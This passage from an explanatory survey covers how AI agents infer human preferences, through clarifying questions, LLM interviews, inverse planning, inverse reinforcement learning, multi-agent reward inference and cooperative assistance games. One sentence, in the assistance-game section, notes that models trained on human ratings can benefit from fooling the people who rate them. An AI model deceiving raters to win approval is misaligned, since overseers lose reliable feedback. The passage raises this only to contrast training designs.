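In one of their examples, a pub is worth 40 to a visitor who likes social activities and 20 to one who does not. Suppose half the visitors like social activities, there is time for one stop, and a museum is worth 30 to everyone. If the guide doesn't ask, either stop is worth 30 on average. If the guide asks, those who like social activities can go to the pub and the rest to the museum, which raises the average to 35. The question is worth asking if asking it takes less than 5 off that average.

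Lindsay and colleagues had to adjust their planner before it would ask anything. Like many fast planners, it simplifies the problem by treating the result of each observation as something it can choose, so it could go to the pub and then "choose" a visitor who likes pubs. They fixed this by awarding a goal's utility when the agent achieves it, and by giving less than the maximum if the relevant preference is still unknown. In simulations with synthetic users, the resulting plans cost 6.6% to 9.9% less than plans for an average user. For a simulated Mars rover's operator, the gain was 9.4% if the agent could ask at any time and 6.7% if it had to wait for a relevant moment.

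These savings depend on how burdensome the modeller assumes a question to be, which is hard to measure. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget that controls how often they ask. It also penalises questions more heavily if they are hard to read or their answers are unlikely to be useful. Timing matters too. The booking agent may waste Ana's time if it asks her about the train before checking for seats, but after it has bought a non-refundable ticket, her answer comes too late.

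People may also discover what they want only when they see a plan. *Preference Elicitation and Explanation in Iterative Planning* proposes a loop for rover teams in which the planner would tell each team member which of their preferences it had dropped and which scheduled activities were related to them. Team members could then correct or add preferences before the next round. In *Explaining Qualitative Preference Models*, by Visser, Hindriks and Jonker, the user explains a preference to the agent. Suppose the agent ranks cost above everything else and suggests the bus, but Ana prefers the train because it arrives before midnight. If the model has no criterion for late arrival, the agent adds one. If it has one but ranks it below cost, the agent asks whether that order is wrong. The update is complete when the model gives both Ana's preference and her reason for it. The agent needs the reason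 because many different changes to the model would fit her choice alone.

### Language models that ask questions

Older methods ask only about attributes that a modeller has already listed, while language models can ask about anything. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had models elicit users' preferences through open-ended conversation, and later work trained models to ask better questions. For example, *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) removed answers from user profiles step by step and trained a model to ask for what was missing. By 2026, assistants commonly asked clarifying questions before answering, and researchers were testing how this affected people.

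Open-ended interviews are a good way to find out what matters to people. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors. An AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions spoke to 139 people, another 154 answered fixed questions, and professional interviewers spoke to 24. Each set of interviews would cost about $5,000 at market prices. The AI interviews uncovered 238 distinct customer needs, the fixed questions 188 and the professionals 109. When compared on 24 interviews each, the AI uncovered 112 needs, the professionals 109 and the fixed questions 76. A planner could use such interviews to find missing features, such as Ana's dislike of arriving after midnight, before estimating any weights.

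Asking people questions also affects how they treat the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one of those two, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves and respected the answer, but recommended a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline.

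| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, since the recommendations fitted the preferences of the people who had answered questions. But those people also missed faults in the matters they had been asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with such a fault, compared with 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. An assistant that has just asked Ana about her budget should therefore not take her approval as evidence that its recommendation is within that budget.

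### Do the answers predict later choices?

Interviews already provide instructions for AI agents that trade on people's behalf, as in the experiments Project Deal and Project Swap. Whether interviews give such an agent enough information depends heavily on what it has to predict.

Asking people has worked best for predicting their attitudes. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour AI interviews with 1,052 American adults. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, which measures social attitudes. It was right 60.4% of the time with demographics alone and 69.4% with the interview. Adding other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.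 However, interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how participants played economic games for real money. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone.

Interviews did no better with moral dilemmas. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults completed a one-hour AI interview and then answered 25 questions about what they would do when values conflict. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer gave 40.7%. The sample is small, but the results make it unlikely that the transcript improves accuracy by much more than three percentage points. A stronger model might not have helped, because the transcripts lacked the necessary information. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the wrong predictions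 on the multiple-choice questions, and for 85% of them it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms and seldom said how they would settle a particular conflict.

Follow-up questions tailored to the person did not solve this problem. Among the 26 people in Su and colleagues' study who answered both kinds, accuracy was 40.2% with tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with fixed ones. Deng and colleagues found a similarly small difference when predicting consumers' ratings of advertisements, where simulated customers built from the two kinds of interview scored 0.743 and 0.742. The AI interviewer found more needs, but this did not make the ratings easier to predict. Tailoring may help most when there is time for only a few questions. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), adaptive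 questions predicted real people's survey answers best when only a few questions were allowed, but fixed sets could do better when more were allowed.

People's choices seem to be more informative than their descriptions of what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of these from the earlier choices and 71% from the written instructions, and it predicted as well from just two earlier choices as from the instructions. The gap came mainly from how participants wrote their instructions, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices. The gap was widest for people whose choices more often violated expected utility theory.

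The average difference is small, but it varied a lot between participants. Choices worked better for about half of them, instructions for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. When Ellis and Huang let people pick which agent would act for them, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance. So a planner can't rely on Ana to know whether to describe her preferences or demonstrate them. It can ask her for both, then check which better predicts a few choices it has held back.

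## What can be learned by watching people act?

Watching Ana takes none of her time, and it can reveal preferences she would never think to mention. But an action is harder to interpret than an answer. The trip Ana takes depends on what she wants, what she believes about her options and how well she plans, but the agent sees only the trip. To learn anything about w, the agent needs a model of how her preferences lead to her actions.

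### From an action to a belief

Planning starts with a goal and produces a plan. Inverse planning, as *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains, starts with the plan and infers the goal. It has four steps:

1. The observer lists the goals or reward parameters the person might have, and gives each a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, a planner calculates Q(s, a), the expected return if the person takes action a in state s and plans well from then on.
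3. A likelihood turns these values into predictions. A Boltzmann-rational person takes action a with probability exp(βQ(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all the available actions. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.
4. When the person acts, the observer uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior.

Suppose Ana's w is either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely, and β is 2.

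| Ana takes | Chance if w = 0.9 | Chance if w = 0.1 | New probability that w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 57% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Train | 31% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Plane | 12% | 57% | 0.17 |

The observer learns nothing from a train trip, because the train is worth 0.6 to Ana under both possible values of w. If w could also be 0.5, a train trip would be slight evidence for that value. A second bus trip would raise the probability that w is 0.9 from 0.83 to 0.96. This probability also depends heavily on β. After one bus trip, it is 0.60 if β is 0.5 and more than 0.999 if β is 10.

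When the person takes several steps, the observer multiplies the likelihoods of all the steps. If the person can't see everything, the observer also has to infer what they believed at each step, because people act on their beliefs rather than the true state.

The approach comes from cognitive science. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asked which of several marked places it was heading for. Models that inverted a planner closely matched people's judgments. In later experiments, people watched a student look for lunch on a campus where some food trucks were out of sight. When the student walked past the nearest truck, looked round a corner and then turned back, people concluded that the student had been hoping to find a truck that wasn't there.

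Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to reward functions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the first algorithms as looking for the reward under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. Later ones mostly assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour. IRL overlaps with inverse planning, but inverse planning typically compares a few goals after a few actions, while IRL typically fits a whole reward function to many demonstrations. A learned reward is more useful than a copy of the behaviour when circumstances change. If a coach service opens, for example, the agent can use an estimate of w to decide what to do, whereas a copy of Ana's habit of taking the bus would not help.

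Watching can still take up the observer's time. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), 222 people played a treasure hunt in which they could search for an amulet themselves or pay a little to watch another player who knew where it was. People's behaviour correlated at 0.83 with that of a model that inferred the other player's goal and watched only while the expected benefit exceeded the cost. On one map, people watched for about three steps on average, but for seven after the experimenters added two more places where the amulet could be. Most didn't watch at all when the other player's route could not help them.

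### Imperfect planners and language models

The calculation above assumes that people plan all the way to the goal, apart from some noise. Real people often plan a few steps, act, and plan again. Someone in a maze might use their only key on one door, then find a second locked door behind it. An observer who assumes complete planning would conclude that they never wanted the treasure behind both doors. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models people as replanning along the way. Its algorithm keeps a set of possible goals and partial plans, and extends the plans only as new actions arrive. It inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL methods, including when people's plans failed or they had to backtrack.

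These methods used to require researchers to list every possible goal, belief and action in advance. Language models can suggest plausible ones, so several recent systems use a language model to build the probabilistic model or estimate its probabilities, and then apply Bayes' rule.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, adapted the food-truck experiment. A diner who can see an open Chinese restaurant walks on until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed, and returns to the Chinese one without trying the Mexican one. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Given 20 possible explanations, GPT-4o assigned this one a probability of 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. When GPT-4o estimated only the likelihood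 of each action, and Bayes' rule was used to calculate the probability of each explanation, the figure was 48.4%. With two other prompting methods, the estimated probability that the diner liked Chinese food best rose, because those methods gave too much weight to the final choice.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets the language model decide which variables to include. The system starts with the smallest model that could answer a question. If the answer is uncertain, it adds a variable, such as a belief or a goal, or looks at an earlier step, as long as the gain in certainty is worth the extra computation. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and the question is whether she thinks they are fresh. The first model gives a probability of 0.5. The system then adds her goal and the fact that she keeps arranging the bouquet, which is evidence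 that she thinks the roses are fresh. Across five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. With variables researchers chose by hand, it scored 82.7%.

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used models of up to 405 billion parameters to estimate how likely each action was. They trained a small model on simulated household tasks, then adjusted the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small model's probabilities after training to those before. The system scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about videos of a person searching for objects at home. The best earlier system scored 76.7%, and people scored 93.0%.

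Language models can also write the planning model as code. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate written instructions and images into a formal description of the world and the person. This let the system handle new rules, such as "each key opens a door of a different colour". A separate program then inferred the person's goals and beliefs. Its answers matched people's judgments much better than the language model's own conclusions from the same description.

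These comparisons used language models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how much newer models would gain from explicit inference. The MMToM-QA videos come from a household simulator. A high score shows that a system can work backwards from simulated behaviour, but Ana may plan quite differently from a simulated person.

### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Even unlimited observations of a perfect planner would leave many rewards possible. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, like the free choice of scale and zero point for utilities. But if the observer assumes only that Ana's behaviour is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every action optimal. The Boltzmann model rules out this reward unless she chooses completely at random, because it assigns equal probabilities to actions of equal value.

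Even under the Boltzmann model, observed choices cannot distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. Shaping adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where φ can be any function of the state. This changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount, −φ(s), so the choice probabilities stay the same.

Suppose Ana takes a shuttle to the station and then a train, with γ = 1 and φ equal to 5 at the station and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward adds 5 for the shuttle and subtracts 5 for the train, so the total is unchanged. If the shuttle then starts running all the way to her destination, an agent that had attached these rewards to the two actions would still add 5 for the shuttle but no longer subtract 5 for the train, so it would overvalue the new service by 5.

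If Ana kept choosing other options over the new service, the agent could discover its mistake. More generally, observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments removes this ambiguity. But many decisions can be made without removing it. For example, an agent that only has to book the old route can use either reward.

The problem is worse if the observer does not know how well Ana plans. Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and show that every reward function fits every policy under some planner. If Ana always takes the bus, at least three odd explanations fit perfectly:

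- She has no preferences, and her planner outputs "bus" whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same actions, in which the reward is negated and the planner minimises it instead of maximising it. In the example with two values of w, the observer might think β is equally likely to be 2 or −2, where a negative β means that Ana tends to choose worse options. If so, the probability that w is 0.9 after she takes the bus is 0.48. The original result of 0.83 therefore depended on assuming that she tends to choose what she prefers.

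Preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A short program can build each of the three odd explanations from the policy, so they are all close to the minimum length. The mirror image of a sensible explanation is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person is longer than the odd explanations, because it has to specify the person's many biases. However, program length depends partly on the choice of programming language.

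They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a plausible reward. These can't be learned from behaviour alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. For Ana, two assumptions are enough to exclude all three odd explanations. The first is that she does better than chance by her own standards, so she can't be indifferent to everything or trying to do badly. The second is that she cares only about cheapness and speed, so she can't value taking the bus for its own sake. The theorem therefore rules out inferring preferences without normative assumptions, but fairly weak ones can be enough if they are true.

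### When the model of the person is wrong

The usual assumptions about how people choose are often false. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the most common models of behaviour, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational choice, and finds that very mild errors in such a model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

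This can happen under the Boltzmann rule because the inferred difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β. If β is 2, a traveller who flies once in a thousand trips instead of once in a hundred appears to value the plane about 1.15 less, relative to the bus. That is more than the range of Ana's utilities, yet the behaviour differs on fewer than one trip in a hundred. A few accidental bookings could change the estimate by as much.

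Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones because they don't average out. Suppose Ana's w is 0.1, so she would rather fly, but she always puts off booking until only the bus has seats. An observer who thinks she had a free choice gives w = 0.9 a probability of more than 0.999 after five trips. More trips make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The model also fails when someone acts to teach the observer, because they choose actions partly for what those actions reveal.

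*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to reduce these errors. A modeller can add known biases by hand, such as Ana's habit of booking late, and infer their strength together with w. Alternatively, the agent can learn how she behaves from data. This works best when her preferences are already clear. For example, if only price and speed matter to her, and one option is both cheaper and faster than another, she should choose it whatever her w is. How often she doesn't is evidence about her planning.

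### Watching several people at once

Different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every morning and both keep left. Each may prefer the left, or they may only want to be on the same side as each other. In both cases, neither would gain by switching alone, so keeping left is a Nash equilibrium. But a driver who only wants to match others will keep right in France, where an assistant that had inferred a preference for the left would give dangerous advice.

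To weigh the two explanations, the observer has to assume something about how the drivers came to keep left. Suppose the drivers are initially as likely to prefer the left as to want only to match each other. If drivers who only want to match are equally likely to settle on either side, seeing both keep left raises the probability of a preference for the left from one half to two thirds. If a law would have made them keep left anyway, the probability stays at one half.

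Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible set, which contains all the rewards that fit an observed equilibrium. In their example, two hunters each choose between a hare and a stag, which takes both of them to catch. If both hunt the stag, the observer learns only that neither would do better by switching to the hare while the other kept hunting the stag. The other rewards could be anything, including values that make the stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does. With one person, all optimal policies for a given reward are equally good, but in a game, different equilibria can have different values, and a reward that fits one equilibrium may create others that the real game doesn't have.

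One option is to require the reward to fit every equilibrium of the true game, but finding even one can take too much computation. The main proposal is to assume that players choose with some randomness. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player is Boltzmann-rational given how often the others choose each action. Occasional departures then provide evidence about the other outcomes.

This helps, but the drivers' preferences remain ambiguous. Suppose they get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and β is 3. In one equilibrium, each keeps left 93% of the time. An observer who knows β can work out that keeping left is worth 0.86 more than keeping right, averaged over the other driver's choices. For a driver who wants to match, keeping left is worth 1 more when the other driver keeps left and 1 less when the other keeps right, which averages to 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. However, a driver who values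 keeping left 0.86 more whatever the other does would behave identically. As Freihaut and Ramponi point out, an observer can learn only this average from the behaviour. They show that rewards in zero-sum games become identifiable up to a constant if each reward is the sum of separate parts, one for each player's action. That assumption would rule out a preference for matching.

Freihaut and Ramponi also treat this kind of equilibrium as unique, but it is not always so. The drivers' game has three equilibria when β is 3: both drivers keep left 93% of the time, both keep right 93% of the time, or both choose each side half the time. It has more than one whenever β is above 2. So an observer who knows the drivers' rewards exactly may still be unable to predict which side they will use on a new road.

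An observer can also model how people adapt to one another. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) assume that each player responds, with Boltzmann noise, to what the other did last time. This process has the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. Left and right are interchangeable in the matching game, so drivers who only want to match would keep left half the time in the long run. An observer who used this model would therefore take 93% on the left as strong evidence that the drivers prefer the left. Under quantal response equilibrium, the same behaviour could also come from drivers who only want to match. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also test an estimator based on correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light.

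Several explanations usually remain, so some researchers estimate the whole set of feasible payoffs and choose within it later. A planner could then use minimax regret, as it does with incomplete answers. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, show that estimating this set can be impossible if people play an exact equilibrium. A driver who sometimes keeps right must value both sides equally, while one who never does may strongly prefer the left. The two imply very different sets of payoffs, but an observer cannot always distinguish "never" from "once in a million" in any fixed number of mornings. Estimation becomes possible if every action that players use has some minimum frequency, or if the observer accepts approximate equilibria. With approximate equilibria, the observer needs more observations as the permitted error shrinks.

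Adding people also increases the number of joint actions, which are the possible combinations of everyone's choices. Ten travellers with three options each have 59,049 joint actions. The number of observations in Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee grows with the number of joint actions.

Other researchers look for one useful reward instead of the whole set:

- Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, choose the utilities under which players could gain least, in total, by changing their actions alone. In simulated competition between firms, this stayed accurate with noisy data, while an established method produced degenerate estimates. Since utilities of zero would reduce the possible gain to nothing, a modeller has to rule them out separately.
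- *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which behaviour in competitive games determines the reward, and returns a set of possible rewards when they fail.
- *MA-UITD* (2026), which covers games where interests may partly agree, looks for a representative reward for each individual that makes the observed actions more likely than the alternatives. It does not claim to find the true one.

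Observing people with different partners can resolve some of the ambiguity. When one of the drivers meets someone who keeps right 90% of the time, we would expect that driver to keep left only 8% of the time if they want to match the other person, but still 93% of the time if they prefer the left.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses this idea to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. In its model, a person's reward is their own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in the group. A positive λ means the person is altruistic, and a negative λ means they want others to do badly. For example, Ana may take the train with Ben because she likes trains, or because he does and she wants to please him. If she also takes the bus with Cara, who likes buses,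 the second explanation becomes more plausible.

Intrinsic rewards can provably be recovered up to a constant if each person appears in two groups that affect their situation differently enough. In the best case, observing three people in pairs is sufficient. The proof assumes that people know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. It also treats the quantal response equilibrium as unique. Recovering the rewards requires only that each group be in some such equilibrium, but predicting how a new group will behave may require choosing between several.

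In the study's simulations, observing several groups made it possible to recover both intrinsic rewards and altruism accurately. Policies designed to be altruistic but based on estimates that mixed the two could work against the people they were meant to help. An assistant that had seen Ana travel only with Ben could make a similar mistake by booking her a train when she travels alone, even if she had taken it only for Ben's sake.

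## What changes when people know the assistant is learning from them?

People may act differently when they know an assistant is learning from them. If Ana's agent will use this week's trip to decide how to book her next twenty, she has a reason to choose the trip that shows her preferences most clearly, even if another would suit her slightly better this time. The agent can then learn more from her choice, provided it takes into account why she made it. Inverse planning usually leaves out this incentive to teach, but an assistance game includes it.

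### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) begins with a simpler model, the hidden-goal MDP. The person starts with a goal, such as finding a particular folder on a computer. The assistant sees the state and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can choose to do nothing.

The person follows a fixed policy π, which gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. The policy doesn't have to be optimal, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant believes. The assistant therefore faces a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden. Solving it is PSPACE-complete even when each action's effect is deterministic, which makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing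 about the goal until it is too late to help, which Fern and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

A person with a fixed policy can't decide to teach. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second decision-maker. Their game, now usually called an assistance game, consists of:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions for the person, Aᴴ, and another for the assistant, Aᴿ;
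- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depends on both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which gives both players the same reward;
- a probability distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the reward parameter, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

At the start, s₀ and θ are drawn at random, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected return.

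An assistant can share a person's reward without acquiring the person's tastes. If Ana wants coffee in the morning, the assistant does well when she gets it, and has no use for coffee itself.

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, but it is easier than most because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it reduces to a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator, with one hidden state for each combination of s and θ. They also show that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, θ and the assistant's belief about θ. However, the two players would have to agree on this pair before the game starts, which real people and assistants can't do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies how the players could instead learn to work together over repeated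 games.

### Learning and helping at the same time

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that an assistance game leads to better behaviour than a simpler design that first learns a reward function and then optimises it, because the game combines the two stages. The assistant compares asking a question with every other action it could take, so it asks only about preferences that matter for the current task. While it is unsure what the person wants, it also tries to avoid actions that would limit its later choices.

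Suppose again that every value of Ana's w is equally likely, so the agent expects 0.6 from booking the train now and 0.76 from learning w first. Ana is in a meeting until noon, and the agent can hold all three fares until then at a cost of 0.05. An agent that has finished its learning stage treats its current estimate as final and books the train. In an assistance game, the agent holds the fares, asks Ana at noon, and expects 0.71. If the plane is full, it only needs to ask whether she prefers the bus or the train, and if only the bus is running, it doesn't need to ask anything.

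*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same idea to an assistant that gives advice. The assistant learns about the person's biases as well as their reward, and focuses on the uncertainty that affects its next decisions.

Combining the stages also changes how an assistant uses incomplete evidence. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* considers a robot that infers what people want from how they have left their surroundings. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that the residents walk around it. But people have already arranged their home to suit themselves, so the inferred reward strongly favours leaving everything as it is, and a robot that simply optimised it would change very little. In an assistance game, the robot uses the state of the home only to form its initial belief about θ, which it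 can revise when it sees what the residents do next.

Laidlaw and colleagues draw a similar contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat assistants. In that method, people rate responses and the model learns to produce ones they rate highly, so it can benefit from fooling them. In an assistance game, fooling someone does not increase the assistant's reward, because the reward depends on θ and not on the person's approval.

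### Why teaching pays

The reward in an assistance game has no term for teaching, but it often gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items of her choice. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

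Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant would infer that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 1, but the assistant makes 50 of each and the total is 51. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, rather than only when θ is exactly 0.5, as she would if she considered only her own turn.

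People who understand how an assistant learns may therefore not demonstrate the best action, even if the assistant expects them to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a grid map with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An assistant watched a route, inferred the reward, and then planned its own route from a random starting point. It did better after watching routes designed to teach than after watching routes that collected the most reward. In one case, the reward-collecting route went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching route also visited a second good area.

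Teaching worked best when the assistant expected some inconsistency. If it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that predict the same route, and if it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing. A program generated all the routes, so the experiment shows that teaching helps but not that people teach this way. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger games and again found that the person taught and the assistant interpreted her actions as teaching.

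### An assistant that cannot be taught

Researchers call a person pedagogic if they choose actions partly for what those actions reveal, and call an assistant pragmatic if it interprets the actions that way. A literal assistant assumes that the person is only trying to do the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a literal assistant can't be taught at all.

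A person and an assistant take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which one. One block already stands on top of another, and each player has one more to place, with the person going first. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

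Let b be the probability that the assistant initially gives to the low shape. A person who wants the low shape has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape and ignores what her move reveals, either position is equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. When a literal assistant sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(low | side) = b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b).

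The assistant's belief can't rise above this, even if it assumes that the person is more rational, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake. If b is 0.2, the assistant's belief that she wants the low shape rises only to one third. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top, the assistant would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the low shape has no move that will get it.

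More generally, a literal assistant stays uncertain if the move it sees would be a best move for more than one goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the ceiling with four levels of reasoning:

- Level 0 is a person who acts as if she were working alone.
- Level 1 is an assistant that assumes a level-0 person. It usually makes the move that looks best, but not always.
- Level 2 is a person who predicts how the level-1 assistant will respond and chooses her move accordingly.
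- Level 3 is an assistant that assumes a level-2 person. This is the assistant that people would actually use, and the other levels exist only in its calculations.

Suppose b is 0.2 and the level-1 assistant is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The assistant matches the person's choice 34% of the time if she puts her block at the side and 12% of the time if she puts it on top. The table shows the points a level-2 person can expect.

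| She wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | **0.68** | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | **1.76** |

She therefore chooses the side if she wants the low shape and the top if she wants the tall one. If she always makes the better move, the level-3 assistant can infer which shape she wants from one block. It puts its own block at the side in both cases and always completes the right shape.

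This works only because the level-1 assistant sometimes makes mistakes. If it always made the move that looked best, it would build the tall shape whatever she did, so she would have no reason to prefer either move. If it made mistakes very rarely, she would have only a very weak reason, which a person who is not perfectly rational may ignore. With β = 10 for the person and β = 1 for the level-1 assistant, seeing a block at the side raises the level-3 assistant's belief in the low shape from 0.20 to 0.95, but with β = 10 for both, the belief hardly changes.

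Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that four levels are enough for an optimal solution in what they call action-separable games. In these games, when both players are fully rational, each goal has its own best teaching moves, which no other goal shares, and the players can make those moves and still do as well as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The paperclip game is not action-separable, because the person has only three moves to distinguish infinitely many values of θ.

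### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic assistant can misinterpret someone who is just doing the task. In the block example, a person who wants the tall shape might put her block at the side without intending it as a signal, and the assistant would build the low shape. The table shows how often the players complete the right shape if 20% of people want the low shape and the assistant knows this.

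| | The person is teaching | The person is not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 100% | 60% |
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this ranking holds for every game with a shared payoff, although some of the results may tie. The proof has three steps:

- With a teaching person, a pragmatic assistant does at least as well as a literal one, because its policy is the best response to teaching.
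- With a literal assistant, a teaching person does at least as well as one who is not teaching, because her policy improves on simply doing the task.
- With a person who is not teaching, a literal assistant does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because its policy is the best response to her.

Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is therefore at least as bad as mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour, and often worse. A pragmatic assistant can still be a better choice than a literal one, as it is in the block example if more than half of people teach.

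Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn money for the learner's points. Simulated assistants then tried to infer which colours were safe.

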